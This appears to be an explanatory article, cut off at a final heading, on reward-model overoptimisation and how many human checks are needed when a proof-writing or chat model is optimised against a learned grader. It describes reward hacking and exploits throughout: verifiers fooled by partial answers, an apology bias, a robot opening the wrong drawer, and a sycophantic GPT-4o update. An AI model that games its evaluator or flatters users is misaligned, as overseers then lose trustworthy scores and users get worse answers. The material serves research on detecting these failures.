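# How many human-verified checks are needed before optimising against a learned evaluator

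## What is a check, and what are checks for?

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning model that scores another system's outputs in place of a slower and more trusted judgement, usually a person's. Developers of language models use them because people cannot read the many thousands of outputs that a training run produces. The best-known kind is the reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Other kinds include language models that mark answers against a written rubric and models that score a robot's work from camera images.

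All of these models make mistakes. The mistakes do limited harm while the scores are only used to describe outputs. But a system that searches for high-scoring outputs will find bad ones that the evaluator overrates as well as good ones. Someone therefore has to compare some of the scores with the truth, and the number of comparisons matters because they take an expert's time.

### A running example

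Suppose one model writes mathematical proofs and another marks them from 0 to 7, the scale used at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A mathematician can also read the proofs, but careful reading takes so long that she can get through only a few.

The marking model is the learned evaluator. Ground truth is the mark the mathematician would give a proof after reading it carefully, and a check is one such reading. The base policy is the writing model before anyone uses the marks to filter or improve its work (in reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever produces the outputs). An exploit is a proof that gets a high mark from the marking model and a low one from the mathematician.

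*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) contains a simple exploit. A language model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of symbols, but the automatic verifier compares only the last pair with the right answer, so a string with only that pair correct earns the same reward as a fully correct one.

Exploits in real proofs are harder to spot, and a model can produce them without intending to deceive. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write Olympiad proofs, and an experienced member of the team read a sample of them. The reader agreed with the automatic grader on most problems and found no clear evidence that the model was gaming it. On one IMO problem their marks differed substantially, because the reader found an algebraic error and too many gaps in a long computation. Qu and colleagues did not think this was deliberate, since other models often try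 a similar approach to that problem. A high mark on such a proof is still an exploit. The reader's findings also apply only to Gemini 3 Pro, which graded the finished model, and not to GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller model that graded proofs during training.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with human experts as graders of 48 proofs, made by putting deliberate errors into solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The two experts reached an agreement of 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect and large differences count more heavily than small ones, and none of the models did as well. The experts gave identical marks to only 58% of the proofs, but came within one mark of each other on 85%. The mathematician in the example can make mistakes too, but for simplicity we first treat her mark as correct.

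Many experiments use no human checker. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) needed far more judgements than the researchers could afford to buy from people, so it used a large "gold" reward model as ground truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. Checks then cost almost nothing, but they miss the ways the gold model differs from human judgement.

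### Two kinds of optimiser

An optimiser is any process that favours outputs with high evaluator scores. Best-of-n is the simpler of the two in common use. The base policy writes n proofs of the same theorem, the marking model scores each one, and best-of-n selects the one with the highest score, without changing the base policy. If 15 of 16 proofs are sound but untidy and score 5, and the other is an exploit that scores 7, best-of-n selects the exploit.

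Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, changes the model that writes the proofs. In the main training recipe of Qu and colleagues, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 64 problems, and the grader marks all 1,024 proofs. The training algorithm compares each mark with the average for the same problem, then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the better ones more likely and attempts like the worse ones less likely. The updated model writes the next batch, and the process repeats. An exploit that turns up once by luck and scores well therefore becomes a little more likely to turn up again, when it can be rewarded again.

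Training and search can also be combined. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, with a setup close to the running example. They trained a verifier on proofs that mathematical experts had marked, and used the verifier's scores as the reward for a proof-writing model. They then ran large searches for the proofs that scored highest.

### How far the optimiser has moved

The usual measure of the amount of optimisation is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the optimised policy and the base policy. An output's log ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the optimised policy to its probability under the base policy. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over many outputs drawn from the optimised policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat.

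For best-of-n there is a convenient formula, which needs nothing except n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Proofs drawn (n) | KL divergence in nats | Typical factor by which the chosen output has become more probable |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 370 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 22,000 |

The last column is the exponential of the unrounded KL value. KL grows with the logarithm of n, so going from 1,000 proofs to 60,000 adds only about four nats.

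*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. The bound can be very loose. If the base policy has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half, best-of-n can at most make the better output certain, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n outputs are unlikely to contain repeats. Long written proofs rarely repeat word for word, so it should be accurate for them as long as ties are rare. A grader that gives only whole marks will often give several proofs the same top mark, and choosing among those at random moves the policy less than the formula gives.

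Reinforcement learning has no comparable formula, so developers use data from the run to estimate the KL divergence. Some limit it by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward, although Qu and colleagues did not. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so six nats of reinforcement learning may represent much less search than six nats of best-of-n. They advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

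### Goodhart's law

Exploits are an instance of a general principle that the economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. He observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Lecture 9* of a course on training language models, Lambert credits the better-known later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Keith Hoskin. In the running example, the regularity is that proofs with higher marks tend to be better, and the optimiser applies the pressure.

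*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In the regressional kind, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, where the score is true quality plus independent error and both are normally distributed. If the error varies as much as the quality does, a proof that scores two marks above average is, on average, only one mark above average in true quality.

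In the extremal kind, selection leads to cases unlike those in which the measure proved reliable. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model trained on answers where the longer ones were always better, so it keeps rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. They think such effects are the main cause of overoptimisation, the stage at which scores keep rising while true quality falls.

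The causal kind arises when an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, then builds so many that they alter the wind. In the adversarial kind, another party exploits the measure for its own aims. In one story, possibly a legend, British officials in India paid for dead cobras and found that people had begun to breed them. Gao and colleagues believed their 2022 models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that the curves they had measured might not hold for stronger models.

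The mathematician can learn how noisy the marks are by reading ordinary proofs, but she may learn nothing about an extremal fault, because ordinary proofs may never contain it.

### Four jobs for a check

Suppose the mathematician has time to check 100 proofs. The value of her checks depends on which proofs she reads and how her marks are used.

A developer can use checks to train the evaluator. The experts who worked with Shao and colleagues provided checks for this purpose by scoring sampled proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). Datasets are much larger when a gold model does the labelling. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used up to 300,000. For training labels, the question is how many the evaluator must learn from before its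 scores remain reliable under a given amount of optimisation. Aouad and colleagues relate the number of comparisons to the KL divergence that a developer should allow.

She can instead test an existing evaluator before any optimiser uses it. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports such a test of an automatic proof grader. Over 170 models, the grader's results correlated with those of human experts at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. But the grader missed some high-level logical errors and was sometimes too harsh on unusual but correct solutions, so the paper recommends using it alongside human verification. A grader can rank models in roughly the right order and still misjudge an individual proof. Choosing the number of checks for a test is a sampling problem. She needs to know how low an error rate 100 readings can establish, and for which population of proofs.

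It also matters which errors the test counts. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open a particular drawer, using a learned visual evaluator to supply the reward. The evaluator separated successes from failures well overall, and training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, so the results of both customary tests looked good. But the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points.

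When she confirms chosen outputs, she reads only the proofs that the optimiser has selected and that someone intends to rely on. In the largest searches by Shao and colleagues, each problem started with 64 proofs, and each of up to 16 rounds of refinement could add 512 more, so a single problem could produce more than 8,000. Experts then assessed the highest-scoring proofs, and on the 2025 IMO they accepted full solutions to five of the six problems. The number of checks needed for this purpose depends on how many problems need an answer and how many leading candidates she reads for each before accepting one, and hardly at all on how many proofs the model wrote.

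Finally, she can monitor a run in progress, perhaps by reading ten proofs at each of ten stages. She must then decide how many to read each time and how often to look, so that she notices a rise in exploits before the run has gone far. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes a protocol for safety judges that includes this kind of monitoring. During reinforcement learning, other judges measure the change in a rate of bad outcomes, and if the second of these judges measures a significant rise, the run goes to a human audit.

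Monitoring catches only the problems somebody has thought to look for. Lambert describes an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew three days later. The update made the model agree with almost anything users told it. Offline benchmarks had looked good, and users in trials had preferred the new version. Expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

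One reading cannot always serve several of these purposes. Once a proof's mark is in the training data, the proof is no longer a fair test of the evaluator, which is why Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of their comparisons. Reading 100 proofs from the base policy, however carefully she does it, does not confirm the proof selected by a search through 8,000. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning for image generators, lists its human labels by purpose. One person gave 240 labels to set the thresholds of an automatic judge and another 50 to images that the judges had passed. Two other people gave 736 labels for a first human check and 1,196 for a second, in which 133 images received two labels each.

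## Why does an evaluator that is accurate on ordinary outputs fail on optimised ones?

Developers usually state an evaluator's accuracy as an average over ordinary outputs. They might report that the marking model agrees with the mathematician on 90% of the base policy's proofs. But best-of-n selects an unusual proof. It may be excellent, or the marking model may have overrated it.

Ordinary random error in the evaluator makes a search less productive but not harmful. Other kinds of error can leave the developer with a proof worse than one picked at random.

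### Selection on noise

Suppose that marks and true quality have a joint normal distribution, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. Their correlation ρ is 1 for a perfect marking model and 0 for one whose marks have nothing to do with quality. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove that

expected gain in true quality = ρ × expected highest mark among n proofs

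Under these assumptions, a proof's quality equals ρ times its mark plus a remainder that is independent of the mark. Best-of-n selects using only the marks, so the selected proof's remainder is zero on average.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. With ρ = 0.5, the proof selected from 1,000 therefore has a mark 3.2 standard deviations above average, but its true quality is only 1.6 above. Selecting from 16 proofs with a perfect marking model raises true quality by 1.8 standard deviations, while a model with ρ = 0.5 needs a little under 3,000 proofs for the same gain.

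Noise of this kind never makes quality fall as n grows. Each extra proof raises the expected highest mark, and expected quality, which is half that mark, rises too. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show more generally, in *Whether or Where?*, that best-of-n cannot lose quality with larger n as long as outputs with higher scores are better on average, all the way to the top of the ranking. They show that this condition holds whenever the score is true quality plus an independent error from a family of thin-tailed distributions that includes the normal.

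A constant error does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator that overrates every output by the same amount. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks the outputs correctly, so best-of-n picks the same output as it would with a perfect evaluator.

The formula with ρ is unreliable when the distributions are not normal. Correlation describes the whole range of outputs, but best-of-n depends on the ranking at the top. In one of the tests by Reddy M and Karmakar, an evaluator of computer programs had a correlation of about 0.50 with the truth but achieved about 0.32 of a perfect evaluator's result at n = 4,096. Language models judging code had a correlation of 0.12 but achieved 0.74 of the perfect result at n = 32.

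### Rare exploits

Now suppose that one in 100,000 of the base policy's proofs is an exploit, and that the marking model gives it a higher mark than any ordinary proof. Best-of-n selects an exploit whenever at least one turns up among the n proofs, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n

This is 1% for n = 1,000 and 45% for n = 60,000.

Exploits barely change the marking model's average accuracy. Even if every exploit deserves 0 and receives 7, exploits add only 0.00007 marks to the average error. If the mathematician read 1,000 ordinary proofs, she would have a 99% chance of seeing no exploits.

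The table below combines these exploits with the noise described earlier (ρ = 0.5), assuming an exploit's true quality is three standard deviations below average.

| Proofs drawn (n) | Expected quality with noise alone | Chance of selecting an exploit | Expected quality with noise and exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.02% | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1% | 1.57 |
| 3,000 | 1.77 | 3% | 1.63 |
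| 10,000 | 1.93 | 10% | 1.46 |
| 60,000 | 2.14 | 45% | −0.18 |

The selected proof's quality peaks at about 3,000 proofs. At 60,000, the selected proof is slightly worse on average than a random one, although its mark is higher than ever.

Gui and colleagues prove a general limit on this kind of damage. If two evaluators have the same relation between rank and true quality except in the top fraction δ of outputs, their average best-of-n results can differ by at most the full range of the quality scale multiplied by 1 − (1 − δ)^n. With δ = 1/100,000 and a seven-mark scale, the difference is at most 0.07 marks at n = 1,000, but it can reach 3.2 marks at n = 60,000. A flaw at the very top of the ranking therefore has almost no effect until n approaches 1/δ, so success at n = 1,000 is weak evidence that a search will work at n = 60,000.

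Best-of-n can multiply the rate of exploits by at most n, because each of the n proofs has the same small chance of being one. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each reward can make the next exploit more likely. A policy that wrote only exploits, in the same proportions as the base policy writes them, would have a KL divergence from the base policy of log 100,000, or 11.5 nats. That is only slightly more than the 10.0 nats of best-of-n with 60,000 proofs.

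Some exploits come from a bias that the evaluator learned in training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that inadvertently learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. If apologies are rare in ordinary answers, this bias may have little effect on average accuracy, but an optimiser can raise its score by producing apologies more often.

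Exploits can also be much more common than one in 100,000. Reddy M and Karmakar had a language model write dozens of solutions to each of a set of programming problems. The same model then scored the solutions without running them, and the researchers compared its scores with the results of running the code. Among problems whose solutions varied in quality, 13% had at least one solution that the model scored at 0.8 or more but that scored 0.2 or less when run. The researchers had not asked for deceptive code, and when they did ask a model for subtly wrong code, most of what it wrote was correct.

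### Larger errors on worse outputs

An evaluator can also fail without any distinct class of exploits, if its scores vary more for bad outputs than for good ones. Suppose half the proofs are sound and half are confused, and marks have no upper or lower limit. The sound proofs average a mark of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The confused ones average 2, with a standard deviation of 1.5 because the marking model is erratic on them.

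On ordinary pairs, this marking model gives the sound proof the higher mark 97% of the time. But a mark above 7 is four standard deviations above the average for a sound proof and only 3.3 for a confused one, so confused proofs outnumber sound ones by more than 13 to 1 among such marks. About one proof in 4,300 scores that high, so a search for the highest mark will usually find a sound proof among 100 candidates but a confused one among 100,000.

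Gui and colleagues prove that with normally distributed errors of this kind, as n grows, best-of-n eventually selects an output at the quality level where the errors vary most. If that level is below average, a large enough search does worse than random choice. In simulations where errors grew as quality fell, the quality of the selected output clearly declined in four of six settings with at most 512 draws. In one of those four, the evaluator still ordered pairs of outputs correctly 83% of the time.

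### Measuring the decline with a gold model

Gao and colleagues made the foundational measurement of overoptimisation. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the evaluators they trained to imitate it had between 3 million and 3 billion. The policy, a 1.2-billion-parameter language model in the main experiments, answered a broad range of written instructions. As optimisation continued, the policy's score from the gold model rose and then fell, while its scores from the evaluators kept rising.

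They expressed the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. If R is the average gold score, with the base policy's average set to zero, two formulas fit the data:

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d)

Here α controls the initial rise and β controls the later decline. Both depend on the evaluator and differ between the two methods. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the base policy, where it gives an infinite slope.

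Aouad and colleagues offer an explanation for the square root. If true quality is normally distributed, no selection method can raise it by more than √(2 × KL) standard deviations, however good the evaluator. Best-of-n with 1,000 draws has a KL of 5.9 nats, so its limit is 3.4 standard deviations. With a perfect evaluator it comes close, gaining 3.2.

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The gain returns to zero at e times that d, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

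For best-of-n, this implies a slow decline. If quality peaks at n = 1,000, the formula gives a loss of 9% of the gain by n = 60,000 and all of it by about n = 50 billion. Quality falls much faster in the table of exploits because all the exploits there are equally rare and equally bad. A real evaluator probably has many flaws of different sizes, which would spread the fall over a wider range of n.

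Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They think selection on noise explains why the gold score starts to rise more slowly than the evaluator's, and attribute most of β to the extremal effects described earlier. Larger evaluators had a smaller β for best-of-n, so quality held up better under optimisation, and more training comparisons also helped.

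Using a more capable policy had little effect on how the evaluator failed. With the same evaluator, a 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less. But the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the evaluator's score and the gold score was nearly the same.

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for a similar effect, partly because each update starts from the previous one. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement may improve neither the evaluator's score nor the outputs' true quality. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal evaluator scores, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher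 peak.

The gold model had the same general design as the evaluators, so it may share faults with them that a person would notice. Gao and colleagues also point out that their experiment leaves out any difference between what human labellers choose and what they want.

### Does the decline always appear?

Later work has found the same rise and fall in different systems. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train no separate reward model, the best known of which is direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the policy directly on human comparisons, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The trained policy then contains an implicit evaluator, which scores an answer by the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability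 under the base policy.

The researchers used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They varied how far each model could move from its base policy, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the model's summaries were better than human ones. As the models moved further from their base policies, measured by KL divergence, the share of summaries that beat the human ones rose and then fell. Models allowed to move further often did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

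The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the form they used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support a hump-shaped curve but don't settle its exact shape. However, the largest model showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO. GPT-4 is also a learned evaluator, so the measured decline depends on its judgement.

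Rafailov and colleagues also checked how often each implicit evaluator gave the higher score to the answer people preferred. For models of the same size, this accuracy had no visible relation to the quality of the policy's summaries. A developer who looked only at this accuracy could not have told which models had been optimised too far.

The pattern also appears with written rubrics. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the score used as the reward kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Reddy M and Karmakar report a steeper fall when they used reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model and measured the true reward by running programs. The true reward fell by 90% as the reward model's scores climbed.

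But other results by Reddy M and Karmakar show that true quality does not always decline. They first tested best-of-n on very short programs in a language with six symbols, using a learned evaluator that did little more than count symbols. True quality peaked at about 512 draws and had fallen well below the peak by 2,048, while selection by running the programs kept improving it. They then tried a richer language with about 10 billion possible programs. True quality levelled off without a clear decline under a weak evaluator, and was still improving under a stronger one at 4,096 draws, the largest number they tried.

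Reward models in common use have given mixed results. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, the answers in the top eighth of the ranking were worse than average. In three of these, selection did harm as soon as n exceeded 1, and one of the three reward models, Nemotron-340B, was very large. In a separate test with up to 256 answers to each mathematics problem, they found no clear decline for any of four reward models when the models were given the question and answer in the normal way.

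These pools are too small to reveal a flaw that affects one answer in 10,000, so the results apply only to modest searches. In those searches, the reward models' accuracy in ranking ordinary answers was still informative. It predicted where a smaller n would help, and did so almost as well as a measure that used only the top of the ranking. The evaluators that failed were mostly ones that also ranked ordinary answers badly.

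### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers often rely on a KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Enormous errors are then rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution.

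Suppose, for example, that the probability that the evaluator overrates an output by more than t points is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 points then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, raises its average score by about 10 points or more, with a KL divergence from the base policy of about 0.15 nats. Another policy could also gain about 10 points by producing errors above a million points once in 100,000 outputs, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats.

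Using outputs further out in the tail of the score distribution can make the policy's KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily small, however high the target average score. The policy then hardly differs from the base policy, so its true quality stays about the same, provided that quality is not itself heavy-tailed. This method fails when scores are normally distributed, because raising the average by 10 standard deviations then requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

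The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the score and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case true quality may grow too. They are more worried about runs that hold KL at a fixed level. The optimiser can then keep raising the score by making its rare exploits more extreme, while giving up quality elsewhere to stay within the limit. A marking model that awards at most 7 marks is safe from this failure because its errors cannot exceed 7, but it can still have the rare exploits described earlier.

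Heavy-tailed errors harm best-of-n in another way. An extraordinarily high score is more likely to come from an enormous error than from excellent quality, so it provides almost no information about quality. Gui and colleagues analysed the case where quality is bounded and errors are independent of it. With normal errors, average quality approaches the best possible as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off above the base policy's average. With heavy-tailed errors, any gain is temporary, and average quality returns to that of the base policy. This return can be very slow. In their simulations, quality showed no decline within 512 draws under the mildest heavy-tailed distribution.

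To check whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores of two open reward models, since heavy-tailed errors would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the scores were close to a normal distribution. Its scores for random strings of text were harder to interpret. They also ran an automated search for strings that Starling would score highly. The best string it found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would use 13 nats to raise its average score by less than 0.03 points. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible strings, so it does not rule out worse ones.

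Thin-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality. They give an example in which the evaluator's errors average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre outputs have any error. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre outputs, and selecting for high scores brings no improvement over the base policy.

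## How many labels must the evaluator learn from before it can bear a given amount of optimisation?

An evaluator trained on more labels usually makes fewer errors, so an optimiser can search harder before quality declines. In most of the research, a label is one comparison between two answers to the same prompt. Theory gives an extremely wide range for the number of comparisons that a given amount of search requires. In experiments, extra labels keep helping, but by less and less.

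### The first 2,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues trained evaluators of many sizes on different numbers of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, evaluators of every size did little better than guessing, and searching with them brought little improvement. Above that number, every evaluator improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

Repeating the same comparisons barely helped. Guessing gives a prediction error of 0.693, and lower is better. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the error to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, the same amount of training as the four passes, brought it to 0.655. The gold scores of the optimised outputs followed the same pattern.

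The figure of 2,000 may not hold elsewhere. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger evaluators did not pass the threshold with far fewer comparisons, since this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results. They warned that the finding could be an artefact of their setup. They also found no simple formula for the effect of more data. The coefficients α and β, which describe the rise and fall of true quality, changed less regularly with the number of comparisons than with the size of the evaluator.

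### A limit on what M comparisons can achieve

Aouad and colleagues looked for the missing formula by asking how much true quality any policy could gain from M comparisons, however cleverly a developer used them. Their model has a large collection of possible answers, each with a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a new prompt with probability p. The developer picks M pairs of answers without knowing their quality, and learns which answer in each pair is better. A policy then chooses a relevant answer for each new prompt, subject to the limit that its average KL divergence from the base policy is at most K.

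They prove that

gain in true quality ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) therefore limits the gain. A developer gets nothing from raising only the larger one, whether through a bigger KL budget or more comparisons.

The part with K is the general limit of √(2 × KL) standard deviations described earlier. The base policy chooses without any knowledge of quality, so the quality of its answers follows the normal distribution. A standard inequality then limits how far the average can rise under any other policy. For every positive number t,

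t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

The last term is the logarithm of the average value of e^(t × (quality − mean)) under the base policy. Dividing both sides by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, the value that gives the tightest limit, shows that the gain is at most σ√(2K).

The part with M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. Even if the developer knew the exact quality of every answer in the comparisons, the policy could do no better than pick the best relevant one. The same algebra, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, shows that this answer is on average at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) better than the mean. Real comparisons reveal less than exact quality, so the limit applies to them too, even if some of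 the labels are wrong.

Aouad and colleagues also describe a procedure that comes fairly close to the limit. The developer takes √(2M) answers and compares every possible pair, which uses about M comparisons and ranks the whole group. For each prompt, the policy draws e^K of the relevant ranked answers at random, or takes all of them if there are fewer, and picks the one with the highest rank. When K and the number of relevant ranked answers are both large, the gain is close to

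σ√(2 × min{K, log(p√(2M))})

### From a KL budget to a number of comparisons

For large budgets, the two formulas give gains that differ by a factor of at most about √2. But the number of comparisons is inside a logarithm, so a small difference in gain corresponds to a huge difference in labels. The table shows how many comparisons each formula requires before the KL budget, rather than the labels, limits the gain.

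| KL budget (nats) | Best-of-n with about the same KL | p | Comparisons needed, from the upper limit | Comparisons needed, from the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,100 | 1 | 200 | 81,000 |
| 6 | 1,100 | 0.01 | 20,000 | 810 million |
| 10 | 60,000 | 1 | 11,000 | 243 million |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.01 | 1.1 million | 2.4 trillion |

In the first row, the policy has to pick the best of about 400 answers to use its full budget of six nats. Two hundred comparisons are enough to include each answer once, but each comparison shows only which of two answers is better. The upper limit assumes that the developer knows exactly how good every answer is after those 200 comparisons. The procedure finds the full ranking by comparing every pair, which takes about 80,000 comparisons for 400 answers.

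The format of the labels causes much of this gap. If the mathematician could give every proof an exact mark on a common scale, she could rank 400 proofs by reading each one once.

A smaller p raises both figures, because fewer of the labelled answers are relevant to each prompt. The upper limit's figure grows in proportion to 1/p, and the procedure's in proportion to 1/p², because the procedure needs a group 1/p times as large and must compare every pair within it. Taken literally, p = 1 would mean that every labelled proof could answer every theorem, which is absurd. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well labels on one prompt carry over to others, and do not estimate it for any real system.

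They advise developers to let the KL budget grow like log(pM), arguing that slower growth wastes labels and faster growth risks overoptimisation. Under this rule, doubling the number of comparisons adds 0.7 nats to the budget, which for best-of-n means roughly doubling n.

This advice gives a rate of growth but not a starting point. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the procedure can make full use of 6.7 nats, and the upper limit is 13.3. In best-of-n sampling, that range runs from about 2,100 to 1.6 million draws.

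The theorem also does not predict the decline in quality that the advice is meant to prevent. Its evaluator scores each answer at exactly its expected quality given the comparisons, so an answer nobody has compared gets an average score. Optimising against such an evaluator never lowers quality on average, and any excess budget goes unused. The theorem does not cover trained evaluators, which often give high scores to unfamiliar answers.

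For the same reason, the figures in the table do not measure safety. They describe the largest average gain that the labels could support, and a developer with enough labels may still have an evaluator with dangerous flaws. For example, the 11,000 comparisons include 22,000 proofs. If these come from the base policy, and exploits make up one in 100,000 of that policy's proofs, the chance that even one of the 22,000 is an exploit is about 20%.

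### Testing the formula with a gold model

Aouad and colleagues then tested whether gains grow with √(log M). They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, covering code, mathematics and other topics, and had a 4-billion-parameter language model write 600 answers to each. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the ground truth by comparing the answers in 300 separate pairs per prompt. The evaluators had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters.

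They trained evaluators on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For each evaluator they tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n achieved. They then fitted four curves to the results from ten evaluators, each with two adjustable constants. For the 0.6-billion-parameter evaluator, the fits were as follows, where an R² of 1 would be perfect:

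| Gain grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M over this range. For the two larger evaluators with clean labels, √(log M) fitted better than log M by a statistically significant margin. For the smallest evaluator, the results do not distinguish between the two, and log M fitted slightly better when some of the labels were wrong.

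The difference matters for extrapolation. If a developer increased the number of comparisons a hundredfold, from 300,000 to 30 million, the √(log M) curve predicts a further gain equal to 59% of the gain between 600 and 300,000, while the log M curve predicts 74%.

One smooth curve fitted all ten evaluators, including one that had seen only 600 comparisons. This suggests that the 2,000-comparison threshold is not universal.

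The fit supports the shape of the formula more than the reasoning behind it. The model assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others. Separate pairs would then identify only the better answer in each pair, and the gain could never exceed 0.56σ, however many pairs the developer bought. Taken literally, the model implies that the evaluators would have gained nothing on the test answers, because those answers did not appear in the comparisons. The real evaluators improved because they learned general features of good answers, which the model represents only crudely, through p. If quality depends on a few simple features, an evaluator might learn them from fewer comparisons than even the upper limit in the table requires.

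The result is also harder to interpret because M increased only by adding prompts. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. A developer who bought 300,000 comparisons on 20 prompts might do much worse.

The choice of n also favoured the evaluators, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to pick the best n for each one. A developer who wanted to stop at that peak would need more checks to find it. The experiment also used no human labels, and instead of reinforcement learning, the researchers gave more weight to high-scoring answers among the 8,192 they already had, as an ideal policy with a KL penalty would. The results were almost the same as for best-of-n, but this method cannot produce an answer that the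 base policy did not write. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and policy training as subjects for future work.

### Labels in the wrong places

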